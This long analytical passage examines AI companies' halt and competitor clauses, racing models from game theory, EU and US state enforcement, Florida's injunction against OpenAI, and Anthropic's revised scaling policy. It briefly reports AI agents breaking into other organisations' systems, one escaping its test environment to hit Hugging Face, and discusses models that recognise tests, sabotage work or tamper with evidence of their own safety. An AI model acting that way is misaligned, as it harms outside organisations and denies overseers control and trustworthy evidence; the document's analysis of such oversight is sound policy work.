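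If the rival's filters get worse, other firms can relax their safeguards further. If the rival repairs its filters or goes out of business, those firms don't have to restore their safeguards unless the clause says so. OpenAI's 2025 announcement of its clause mentions no duty to restore them. A drafter could fix this by making every relaxation expire after a few months, or as soon as the rival fixes or withdraws its model.

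A separate condition that overall risk must not rise much won't necessarily stop firms from relaxing their safeguards one after another, because each firm assesses only its own change. In the case with ten careful firms and no careless rival, the first firm to raise its risk from 1% to 4% adds 2.7 points to the total, and the tenth adds 2.1. The later firms add less because the earlier ones have already made a catastrophe more likely. Each firm can call its own contribution small, but together they add 24 points. A better condition would require a firm to assume that every competitor in the same position will relax its safeguards too.

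### Two accounts of the race

Researchers described this kind of slide long before companies had safety frameworks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. The researchers call *e* "enmity". At 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

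If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/*µ*. The expected loss is ε/*n*, the added chance of a disaster if the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, the team chooses full safety.

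With *µ* at 1 and maximum enmity, two teams face a 50% chance of disaster and five teams an 80% chance. Halving the enmity lowers these chances to zero and 60%. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams reduce the chance that a weak team wins by cutting corners.

The surprising result is that the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two hostile teams know each other's capabilities. A team that can see a rival close behind has a stronger reason to cut back on safety.

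In the model, only the winner's safety counts, so a careful team that loses protects nobody. This gives the premise about restraint some support, but it follows from the assumption that one AI determines the outcome for everyone. The teams also choose their level of safety only once, so none of them can pause, watch what the others do and respond.

Askell and colleagues describe the same problem in words. They say a company "cooperates" if it keeps up an acceptable investment in responsible development and "defects" if it does not. If one company cuts that investment to move faster, the others are more likely to fall behind, so they have a reason to cut theirs too. The companies may end up in about the same positions as before, but with more dangerous systems. They could all have kept up the investment and still competed on everything else.

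Drug companies also benefit from being first, but they don't behave this way. The paper's most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make safety failures expensive enough to keep standards generally acceptable. OpenAI itself said in *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) that competitive pressure could lead AI companies to under-invest in safety, almost six years before it adopted its competitor clause.

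Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- The companies trust each other.
- They gain a lot if all of them cooperate.
- A company loses little if it cooperates and the others do not.
- A company gains little by exploiting the others' cooperation.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

A competitor clause lets a company relax its safeguards if a rival is careless. This limits what a careful company can lose, so the company may be willing to promise more. The clause may also reduce what a rival gains from carelessness, because others can relax their safeguards too. But it gives each company a reason to doubt that the others will keep their safeguards.

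### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

Whether these conditions are enough depends on what each side would do if it could count on the other to stop. Gan assumes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by advancing whether or not the other pauses, although both would prefer a joint pause to a race. In an assurance game, a country prefers to pause if it is confident that the other will too.

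The payoffs below come from Gan's formula, which combines the value of surviving, the value of strategic control and the cost of development. Gan's illustrative figures put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if both countries pause, 20% if only one advances and 40% if both do. Raising the 20% figure to 40% is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

| What happens | Payoff if one country advancing alone brings a 20% risk | Payoff if it brings a 40% risk |
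|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| This country advances, the other pauses | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Both advance | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| This country pauses, the other advances | 0.6 | 0.4 |

With the 20% figure, a country whose rival has paused gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing, so it advances. With the 40% figure, it gets only 2.2 by advancing, so it pauses. With either figure, it advances if it expects its rival to advance. Two developers in the same rivalry can therefore disagree about which game they are playing, because they disagree about how dangerous it is for one of them to continue alone.

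Company leaders have described something like an assurance game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Their answers are only weak evidence of what either would do, because someone in a prisoner's dilemma also prefers a joint pause to a race and might say the same while hoping that only the others would stop.

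In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms improve their technology until they decide to stop for good. Better technology raises a firm's profit and lowers its rival's, but each advance at the frontier risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, a firm keeps going no matter what its rival does. When the risk is high compared with the extra profit, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops.

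If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the time the percentage gain in profit from a little more capability no longer exceeds the rate of disaster risk. One firm can safely stop first because its rival will notice and have no reason to continue alone. If detection is too slow, it is also possible that neither firm ever stops, which makes a disaster certain. With faster but still imperfect detection, both eventually stop, though each would rather stop second.

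Trust also matters, because a firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. If trust is low enough, the firms always race to disaster. If trust is intermediate, they may either stop immediately or race to disaster. Faster detection can at first make the intermediate case worse, because a firm loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first.

In September Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let the firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research now advances at a fixed rate, *g*, which is below the firms' top speed of 1, and a disaster is possible only when the leading firm has moved ahead of it. If *α* is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *λ* the effective rate of disaster in a race, the outcomes are:

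- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms can race but can't sustain a joint slowdown to the pace of safety research.
- If *λ* is between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, they can sustain either.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, they can sustain a slowdown, and always racing is no longer an equilibrium.

With *α* at 2, *β* at 1 and *g* at 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. In an example with *λ* at 0.9, both firms would be better off slowing down together. But a leader that slows down until a determined rival catches up, and then resumes racing, earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. This fits the complaint that slowing down alone is unprofitable, but the loss is small, and a company that cared about harm to the public might accept it. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, and note that firms would find it easier to slow down if they also cared about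 losses to society.

The size of the lead also matters in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states that either race towards superintelligence or pause. The frontrunner may pause from a position of strength, while the state behind is tempted to cut corners. The same promise to stop can therefore be harder for one developer to keep than for another.

### Stopping if a rival stops, and relaxing if a rival relaxes

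"I will stop if you stop" and "I may relax if you do" both make one company's conduct depend on another's, and they can have the same effect. In the prisoner's dilemma above, if a developer is certain to copy its rival, the rival gets 2.5 by pausing and 1.0 by racing. The rival can no longer get 3.2 by advancing while the developer waits, so it does best to pause, whether the developer calls its policy a promise to stop or a threat to race.

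In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can sustain a slowdown under the threat that both will race forever once either one speeds up. A defender of competitor clauses could say they work the same way, because a rival has less reason to drop its safeguards if it knows others may then drop theirs.

This defence has some force before anyone has been careless, provided that the rival believes the threat and would suffer from a race. But a competitor clause takes effect only after deterrence has failed. It then permits a second company to become less careful and gives the first no new reason to improve. A promise to stop if the rival stops is still useful at that stage, because a rival that has second thoughts knows that if it pauses, the other company will too.

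A company that promised it "will" stop if its rival stops must then do something expensive or break its promise. Under a competitor clause, a company "may" relax its safeguards if its rival does, but it has no duty to act either way.

If two companies each promise to stop if the other stops, both can keep racing while each waits for the other. They can avoid this by making each promise depend on the other company's promise instead of its actions: "I will stop on 1 March if you commit to the same." *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) traces this idea to work by Kalai and colleagues in 2010. It also notes that the parties have to reveal their commitment strategies to each other, which is difficult in practice. Companies would need to say exactly what they would stop, and when.

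A company that is unsure what its rival is doing has to stay strict if it may relax only after confirming that the rival is careless, but it can carry on if it must stop only after confirming that the rival has stopped. Carelessness is often easier to confirm than a pause, since anyone can test whether a public model explains how to make a weapon, but it is hard to show that a rival isn't training a new model somewhere. So companies may find it easier to meet the condition for relaxing than the condition for stopping.

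### Judging a rival from outside

Under both kinds of condition, a company with money at stake judges its own competitor, and outsiders can rarely correct a self-serving judgement. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks are still limited, public information is scarce, and there are no standardised external audits.

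Even a promise with no exception for rivals depends on self-serving judgement, because the company decides whether its own safeguards are adequate. An exception for rivals adds judgements about a competitor whose internal records the company can't see. If the same executives make all these judgements under the same commercial pressure, their mistakes are likely to favour continuing development.

Another reply is to involve more people in the decision. Anthropic's 2026 policy requires its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a risk report when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This makes it harder for one executive to talk themselves into an exception. But the board and the Trust rely largely on an assessment that the company's own staff prepared.

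Independent monitoring would address the problem more directly. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, firms can hide new capabilities until they release them. If a firm can hide its progress for six months and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, cheating gains it the equivalent of three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. At intermediate levels of risk, the slowdown lasts only if this delay is short enough. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

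This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous, but teams in their 2013 model choose a safety level only once, after learning how close the race is. In the 2026 model, firms can still respond after learning that somebody has broken a pattern of restraint. Monitoring is therefore more likely to help if it comes with an agreement about what to do with the results.

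Monitoring doesn't have to be perfect to deter cheating. With Gan's illustrative payoffs, a 32% chance of catching a secret advance in time is enough, because a country that gets caught ends up in a race with a payoff of only 1.0. But a country that cheats anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, so a government that wanted to prevent a breakout, rather than only deter one, would need more monitoring.

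A pause also gets harder to sustain the longer it lasts. Computing power keeps growing even when nobody uses it to train stronger models, so a cheat could catch up faster. In Gan's example, the follower needs 12 months to catch a paused leader at the start but only 5.7 months after two years. The two countries can sustain the agreement for about 19 months, after which the monitoring they need costs more than they gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These time limits depend on invented payoffs, but a promise to stop if others stop could fail for this reason even if nobody had cheated.

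The argument for a competitor clause is strongest when the danger is misuse of a released model, and the evidence is also best there because outsiders can test the model. When the danger is loss of control or theft, even a correct finding that the rival is careless would do little to justify weaker safeguards.

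## Whether anyone can enforce a halt clause

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the framework that contained its cut-off for further development, two months after reaffirming that rule. This broke no law, because neither the European Union nor any American state yet required frontier developers to follow a safety framework.

A developer can escape a halt clause by ignoring it, or by deleting it and then going ahead. The rules that have taken effect since 2025 offer some protection against ignoring a clause, but only the European rules do much about deleting one.

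### The European promise to stop

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Independent experts led the drafting of its safety chapter, and Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups.

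Under Measure 4.2, a company that signs may "only proceed with the development" of a model, or with its release or use, if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become unacceptable soon, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before it proceeds. The measure also appears in an online copy, the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

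This is a promise to pause, and it covers training as well as release. Its main weakness is that the company decides what "acceptable" means. The company must define measurable levels of danger, including at least one its model has not reached, allow a safety margin, and justify its method to the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models. That is more than the Seoul commitments required, but a company could still set its levels high.

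The promise is also firmer about release than about training. For unacceptable risk, Measure 4.2 lists steps such as withholding, restricting or recalling a model. It does not list stopping a training run, although the general rule covers it. Developers must do a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, but during training they can run lighter tests unless the results call for more. A company could therefore train a dangerous model for months before making the determination that would have required it to stop.

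Measure 4.2 has no exception for rivals' conduct. It concerns the risks "stemming from the model", which is close to a limit on absolute risk. Other companies' models matter in two narrower rules:

- A model needs no protection against theft if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The marginal-risk argument supports this exemption, but one careless release of a powerful open model would extend it to every developer with weaker models.
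- A company has lighter duties for a model that is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". The company must know the reference model well, and must have no reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. A careless rival's model would normally fail both tests.

The second rule lets a company relax safeguards by comparing its model with a safe one, but a competitor clause uses a dangerous model for the comparison. A company could still try to introduce a competitor clause by defining "acceptable" risk relative to what rivals have released. It would then have to persuade the AI Office that this definition kept its own model's risk acceptable, which would be hard if the model had just become easier to misuse.

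A signatory that deleted the halt clause from its framework would have to send the AI Office the new version, unredacted, within five business days of approving it, and explain the changes. The deletion would not release the company from the commitment, because Measure 4.2 of the Code would still apply. To be released, the company would have to withdraw its signature from the Code and show in some other way that it complied with the Act.

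The legal position of a signatory that ignored the clause would be less certain. The Code is voluntary, so the question would be whether the company had broken the Act itself. Under the Code's terms, even full adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

### What the Commission can order

The Commission has been able to enforce these obligations since 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Under *Article 93* of the Act, as published by the Commission, it may ask a provider to comply with certain duties, to add safeguards after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The article doesn't mention stopping training. The Commission could argue that a pause is one of the "mitigation measures" it may request, but a company could reply that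 the article only spells out powers over models on the market.

The same article provides a more promising route. The Commission can make a company's commitments to address a systemic risk binding, but only if the company is under investigation and offers them itself. A developer's offer to stop training until it had repaired its safeguards might thus become a legal obligation.

The maximum fine for inadequate safeguards is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A company with €20 billion in sales could be fined up to €600 million.

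The AI Office sent its first requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives it as 29 August. Some of the requests were about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of released models. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the office can evaluate a model itself.

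A harder test came in October, when the office began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Several of the attacks happened during tests, and some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* described narrower coverage than the Code's wording suggests. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing unless a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with the AI company Hugging Face.

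If that remains the Commission's position, the regulator may be unable or unwilling to enforce a halt clause until a model has escaped or gone on sale, even though signatories have promised to stop developing any model whose risks are unacceptable. According to cash.ch, the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, also spoke about sale, saying that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

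Staffing also limits enforcement. When the experts who chaired the drafting published the safety chapter, they urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and complained that nobody at the AI Office was assigned to follow frontier developments. A regulator that learns about a training run from the developer's own reports will struggle to judge when the run should have stopped.

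### What the American state laws add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The words "comply with" make a company's own promises legally binding. If a framework included a halt clause and the developer ignored it, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a frontier developer, although a public finding that it had broken its safety promises might hurt it more.

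The law doesn't require a developer's framework to promise a halt at any particular point, but the framework must describe how the developer reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. A developer that includes a halt clause may later delete it if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the justification, which could be that rivals have no such clause.

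New York came closer to a ban. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The prohibition made no exception for what rivals did, and a developer could not have removed it by editing its own framework. The final amendments dropped it and brought the law close to California's, so New York also enforces whatever commitments to stop a company has written, if any.

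California's attorney general can hardly act on a breach that nobody outside the company knows about. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits, and an auditor with access to internal records might find such a breach. But an auditor who only checks whether a developer has followed its framework will pass a developer whose framework never requires it to stop.

### One document for the law and another for the company

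A law like SB 53 enforces whatever a company writes in its framework, which gives the company a reason to write less. Anthropic and OpenAI have each responded with two documents. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. Zvi Mowshowitz describes this as one submission for the law and a different one "for real".

OpenAI took the same step on 28 May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is the company's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, including practices "that go beyond current legal requirements".

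| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 text | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | The company's own policy | Official framework under SB 53; public summary for the EU Code |
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Release | Only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | "Not deployed" while the remaining risk is above acceptable levels |
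| Development | Halt at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified a standard | May continue if the risk is acceptable; no express duty to stop if it isn't |
| Rivals | Competitor clause with four conditions | No competitor clause |

The legal document is stricter in some ways. It covers much smaller disasters as well as manipulation, whereas OpenAI had removed the related risk of persuasion from the Preparedness Framework. It also has no competitor clause, so OpenAI could not satisfy it just by showing that a rival was more careless.

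The legal document is weaker, however, on halting development. Its second and third tiers for biological risk are nearly the same as the High and Critical levels of the Preparedness Framework, but reaching the third tier doesn't trigger a halt in development. One sentence allows "continued development" where the remaining risk is acceptable, which implies that development should otherwise stop, but the explicit prohibition covers only deployment. The risk process also applies only to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally, so it may not cover a model still in training.

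OpenAI's promise not to release a model while the risk is unacceptable is the one California can most clearly enforce, though OpenAI itself judges what is acceptable. The attorney general would have the strongest case if internal records showed that the company had judged the risk unacceptable and released the model anyway.

The promise to halt development at the Critical level is much harder to enforce. California could argue that both documents are binding because OpenAI describes its practices as the two "together". It could also use SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. That ban might apply to a company that advertised a halt clause while secretly ignoring it, but not to one that openly removed the clause. In Europe, OpenAI is bound by Measure 4.2 as a signatory, and the unpublished version of its framework may contain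 more about development than the public summary.

A company can keep two documents in good faith. OpenAI says it wants the Preparedness Framework to reflect evolving science and to be free of the laws' definitions, such as thresholds based on computing power. Companies might also stop making ambitious commitments if they risked a penalty for each one. But readers can mistake a company's strictest promise for a legal duty when it keeps two documents. The commitment Anthropic withdrew in February 2026 was in its RSP, which it could revise without a regulator's consent.

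METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows that a document written mainly to fit the EU Code can set conditions for every stage. METR wrote it for a hypothetical developer and doesn't present it as ideal. The template requires a developer to have strong protection against theft before it develops a model that succeeds half the time at machine-learning projects that take an expert at least eight hours. Before staff may use the model, a governance board and an outside organisation should approve a safety case. These are usable halt conditions because an outsider can tell whether the approvals exist.

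Even this template includes a small exception for competition. It tells developers to avoid scaling up designs whose reasoning people can't monitor or, "if necessary for competitiveness", to be open about the capabilities and risks of such models.

### Promises that companies have already missed

The best-documented complaints are about late or missing documents, which outsiders can check for without access to a company's records. The Seoul signatories were to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. xAI released only a draft that month and said it would have a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline and published the framework in August.

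Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual safety documentation, which appeared weeks later. Sixty British members of parliament accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about its testing. Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that outside testers had examined the model. The company may well have done the tests on time, but nobody outside could use the results to object before the release, which is much of the reason for publishing them.

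A dispute under SB 53 involved a commitment closer to a halt clause. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully. The group said OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required these safeguards because OpenAI was treating the model as High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement for models that could also act independently over long periods. It told Fortune it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

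The allegation doesn't prove a violation, and OpenAI's reading may be what its staff intended. But a company that writes an ambiguous safeguard rule and then explains what it meant has an advantage over anyone trying to enforce the rule. OpenAI published its separate governance framework three months later. The timing doesn't show a motive, but a similar complaint would now be harder to bring because OpenAI no longer names the Preparedness Framework as its framework under the law.

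These cases are evidence about whether companies meet deadlines and follow procedures, which is easier than giving up a model. None of them involved a company that had found its safeguards inadequate and was required to stop.

### Outside grades

Where regulators have little power, researchers try to embarrass companies into writing better promises. The French nonprofit SaferAI, whose founder had criticised the first responsible scaling policy, rated companies' risk management by comparing their published policies with established practice in other industries. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Stelling, Murray and colleagues gave twelve companies similarly low scores in their academic grading. Murray worked at SaferAI, so the two results are not independent.

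The Future of Life Institute used a broader method for the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, in which independent experts graded eight companies on public evidence and their survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or D−. No company scored above a D on existential safety, a category that includes whether a company has a credible plan for keeping very advanced AI under control. The institute campaigns for a halt, and the grades depend on the experts' judgement of what counts as an adequate plan. Still, SaferAI also put Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, using a different method.

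METR's comparison of twelve frameworks awards no grades, but it is more useful for finding out whether a halt clause exists at all.

These assessments mostly measure what companies have written or disclosed, so they can't show how a company would behave if a pause became expensive. A company that deletes a promise may lose marks, which is a small deterrent if customers, employees or politicians care about the grade.

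### Florida asks a court for a halt

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, tried to stop development without relying on a halt clause. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June in a state court in Highlands County, named OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, after a shooting at Florida State University in which the accused gunman had used ChatGPT. According to EPIC, a privacy organisation, the state wanted the court to enforce Florida's consumer protection law, restrict the collection of children's data and stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe. EPIC does not list a halt to development among these aims.

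On 28 September Florida Attorney General Uthmeier moved for a temporary injunction to bar OpenAI from developing any AI models without "independent third-party guardrails and approval", as reported in WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). The motion also sought to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. To justify the injunction, it cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and Altman's own calls for a slower pace. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* quotes Uthmeier's claim that the defendants "have publicly endorsed" the injunction and had asked the government to "tie them to the mast".

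The proposed order is stricter than any company framework about who decides. An independent party would have to approve new development, so OpenAI could not resume just because it was satisfied with its own safeguards. The order would also make no exception for what rivals do. But it would bind only OpenAI, and the demand, as WLRN reports it, does not specify who the independent party would be or what standard a model would have to meet.

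OpenAI replied that it had paused training of its most capable models three days earlier and would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* reports that OpenAI also said governments have an important role in setting safety standards and offered to work with Florida and other states on rules for the whole industry. Both sides can use the pause in court, OpenAI to argue that an emergency order is unnecessary and Florida to argue that stopping is feasible and that the company should not be the one to decide when to start again.

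Florida's June lawsuit is largely about how OpenAI marketed ChatGPT and treated its users in the state. The motion seeks an order against all new models, which would go far beyond correcting that conduct. OpenAI could also argue that a state consumer law gives a Florida judge no authority over training elsewhere. Neither objection is certain to succeed, but Florida has to overcome both because it is not accusing OpenAI of breaking a binding promise to stop. The judge had not yet ruled when FOX 13 reported the motion.

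Developers' proposals for federal law would not necessarily fill this gap. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or reverse deployments that fail its tests, but the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a deployment.

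## Anthropic withdraws its unilateral promise to pause, February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe until safeguards kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced it with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which contains no such commitment. The new policy requires Anthropic to delay a dangerous model only if Anthropic is clearly ahead of its rivals or if they all have strong safety measures.

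### Company plans and industry recommendations

Most of the new policy's substance is in a table that lists, for each of four dangerous capabilities, what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans regardless of what other companies do, but it writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

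| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all frontier developers | Does Anthropic expect to meet the recommendation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that use or theft of the model won't make individuals and small teams much more dangerous | Yes, without a guarantee |
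| Helping expert teams to make new weapons far worse than COVID-19 | Apply protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses; advise policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security near RAND's SL4 | It makes no prediction |
| Sabotage by AI systems that companies rely on heavily | Report on the systems' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that the systems won't make a later global catastrophe much more likely | Yes, without a guarantee |
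| Automating or greatly speeding up research, including AI research | Security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests, better red-teaming, published reports | Strong arguments that cover leading states, malicious insiders and the AI itself | It expects to lead the industry but gives no guarantee |

SL4 is the fourth of five levels on a security scale from RAND, a research institute.

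The two columns differ most on automated research. Anthropic recommends that a developer prevent even its own chief executive from bypassing the rules on internal use, and that it allow for the possibility that AI systems have tampered with the evidence about their own safety. Anthropic's own plan for that stage consists of projects and measurements, and it could complete all of them and still be unable to make the argument it recommends. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the second of two posts with that title, points out that Anthropic presents the recommendations as what it would take to keep the whole industry safe, so by its own account anything less is insufficient.

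The policy has changed much less for known kinds of weapons. Anthropic still says it will keep protections at least as strong as those it activated in 2025, whatever its rivals do. But the policy no longer specifies what Anthropic must stop doing if those protections fail. The company only has to keep its practices in line with its last report or "track and report" any deviation.

### Public goals and Risk Reports

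Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. It describes them as "not hard commitments" and says it will try not to make a goal easier just because it can't reach it. The Roadmap is meant to create pressure for work that competes with the company's commercial priorities. That pressure now comes from the prospect of publicly admitting that a target has slipped, rather than from the prospect of having to stop, as it did under the old policy.

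In February 2026 Anthropic set a public goal of building an in-house method of finding jailbreaks that would match everyone in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. It had only moderate confidence that it would succeed by the deadline of 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September. This is some evidence that public goals can get difficult work done early, although Anthropic judged its own success and missing the deadline would not have delayed any model.

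The other addition is a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers all public models and any internal models that pose significantly more risk, including those Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. For each threat, the company estimates the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. Going ahead now depends on whether the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer think the benefits are worth the risk. They approve the report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

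A reader of these reports has to judge a long argument. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about misaligned models on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists ways the case could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes. This is much more informative than a pass mark, but an outsider can't check it by comparing two numbers.

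Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, and the public version leaves out so much that a reader can't assess the conclusions. Reviewers need relevant expertise and can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. They receive a nearly complete copy within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the executives have already approved the report, and reviewers can object but can't block anything.

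### The three scenarios in Appendix A

The promises to delay are now in Appendix A, headed "Commitments Related to Competitors".

The "Anthropic in the lead" scenario applies if the company has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then produce a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment until it can. The duty also ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it leads by six months but needs nine to build a missing safeguard, the delay will use up its lead, and the duty will end at least three months before the safeguard is ready.

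The case "Competitors have strong safety measures" applies when Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can argue convincingly that the risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay until it does. This duty does not apply if even one of those competitors cannot make that argument.

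Under "general upleveling", if a competitor's version of a particular safeguard is significantly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to catch up. It will not necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

| Rivals' position | Anthropic's duty if its highly capable model lacks adequate safeguards |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none is close | Delay until the risk is contained or the lead is gone |
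| Some are close, with strong evidence that all of them are careful | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| Some are close, and one is careless | No duty to delay |
| Some are close, and nobody outside knows how careful they are | No duty to delay |
| Nobody outside knows whether any is close | No duty to delay |

The last two rows may turn out to apply most often. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement. Both duties to delay require positive evidence about rivals, so when Anthropic is unsure, the policy favours continuing development.

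Both duties also cover only highly capable models, a term Anthropic currently applies only to models that can speed up AI research. A model that could help an expert team design a new pandemic pathogen, but could not speed up AI research, would not trigger either duty, even if Anthropic were years ahead of everyone else.

### One model under the old policy and the new

In a hypothetical case, Anthropic has trained a model that could double the pace of AI progress. Before staff begin using it, they discover a security flaw that would let an ordinary criminal gang copy the weights. The flaw puts Anthropic's security below the ASL-3 standard, and engineers need four months to fix it. A rival with equally poor security is about two months from having a similar model.

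Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would first look for an interim measure that gave the same assurance, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. If they found none, Anthropic would have to withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also have to stop training equally or more capable models until its security met the standard. The footnote about competitors would allow Anthropic to lower the standard, because the rival was about to cross the threshold without equivalent safeguards. To do so, the company would need the board's agreement and would have to acknowledge the overall danger and lobby for regulation. Otherwise, the pause would last the full four months.

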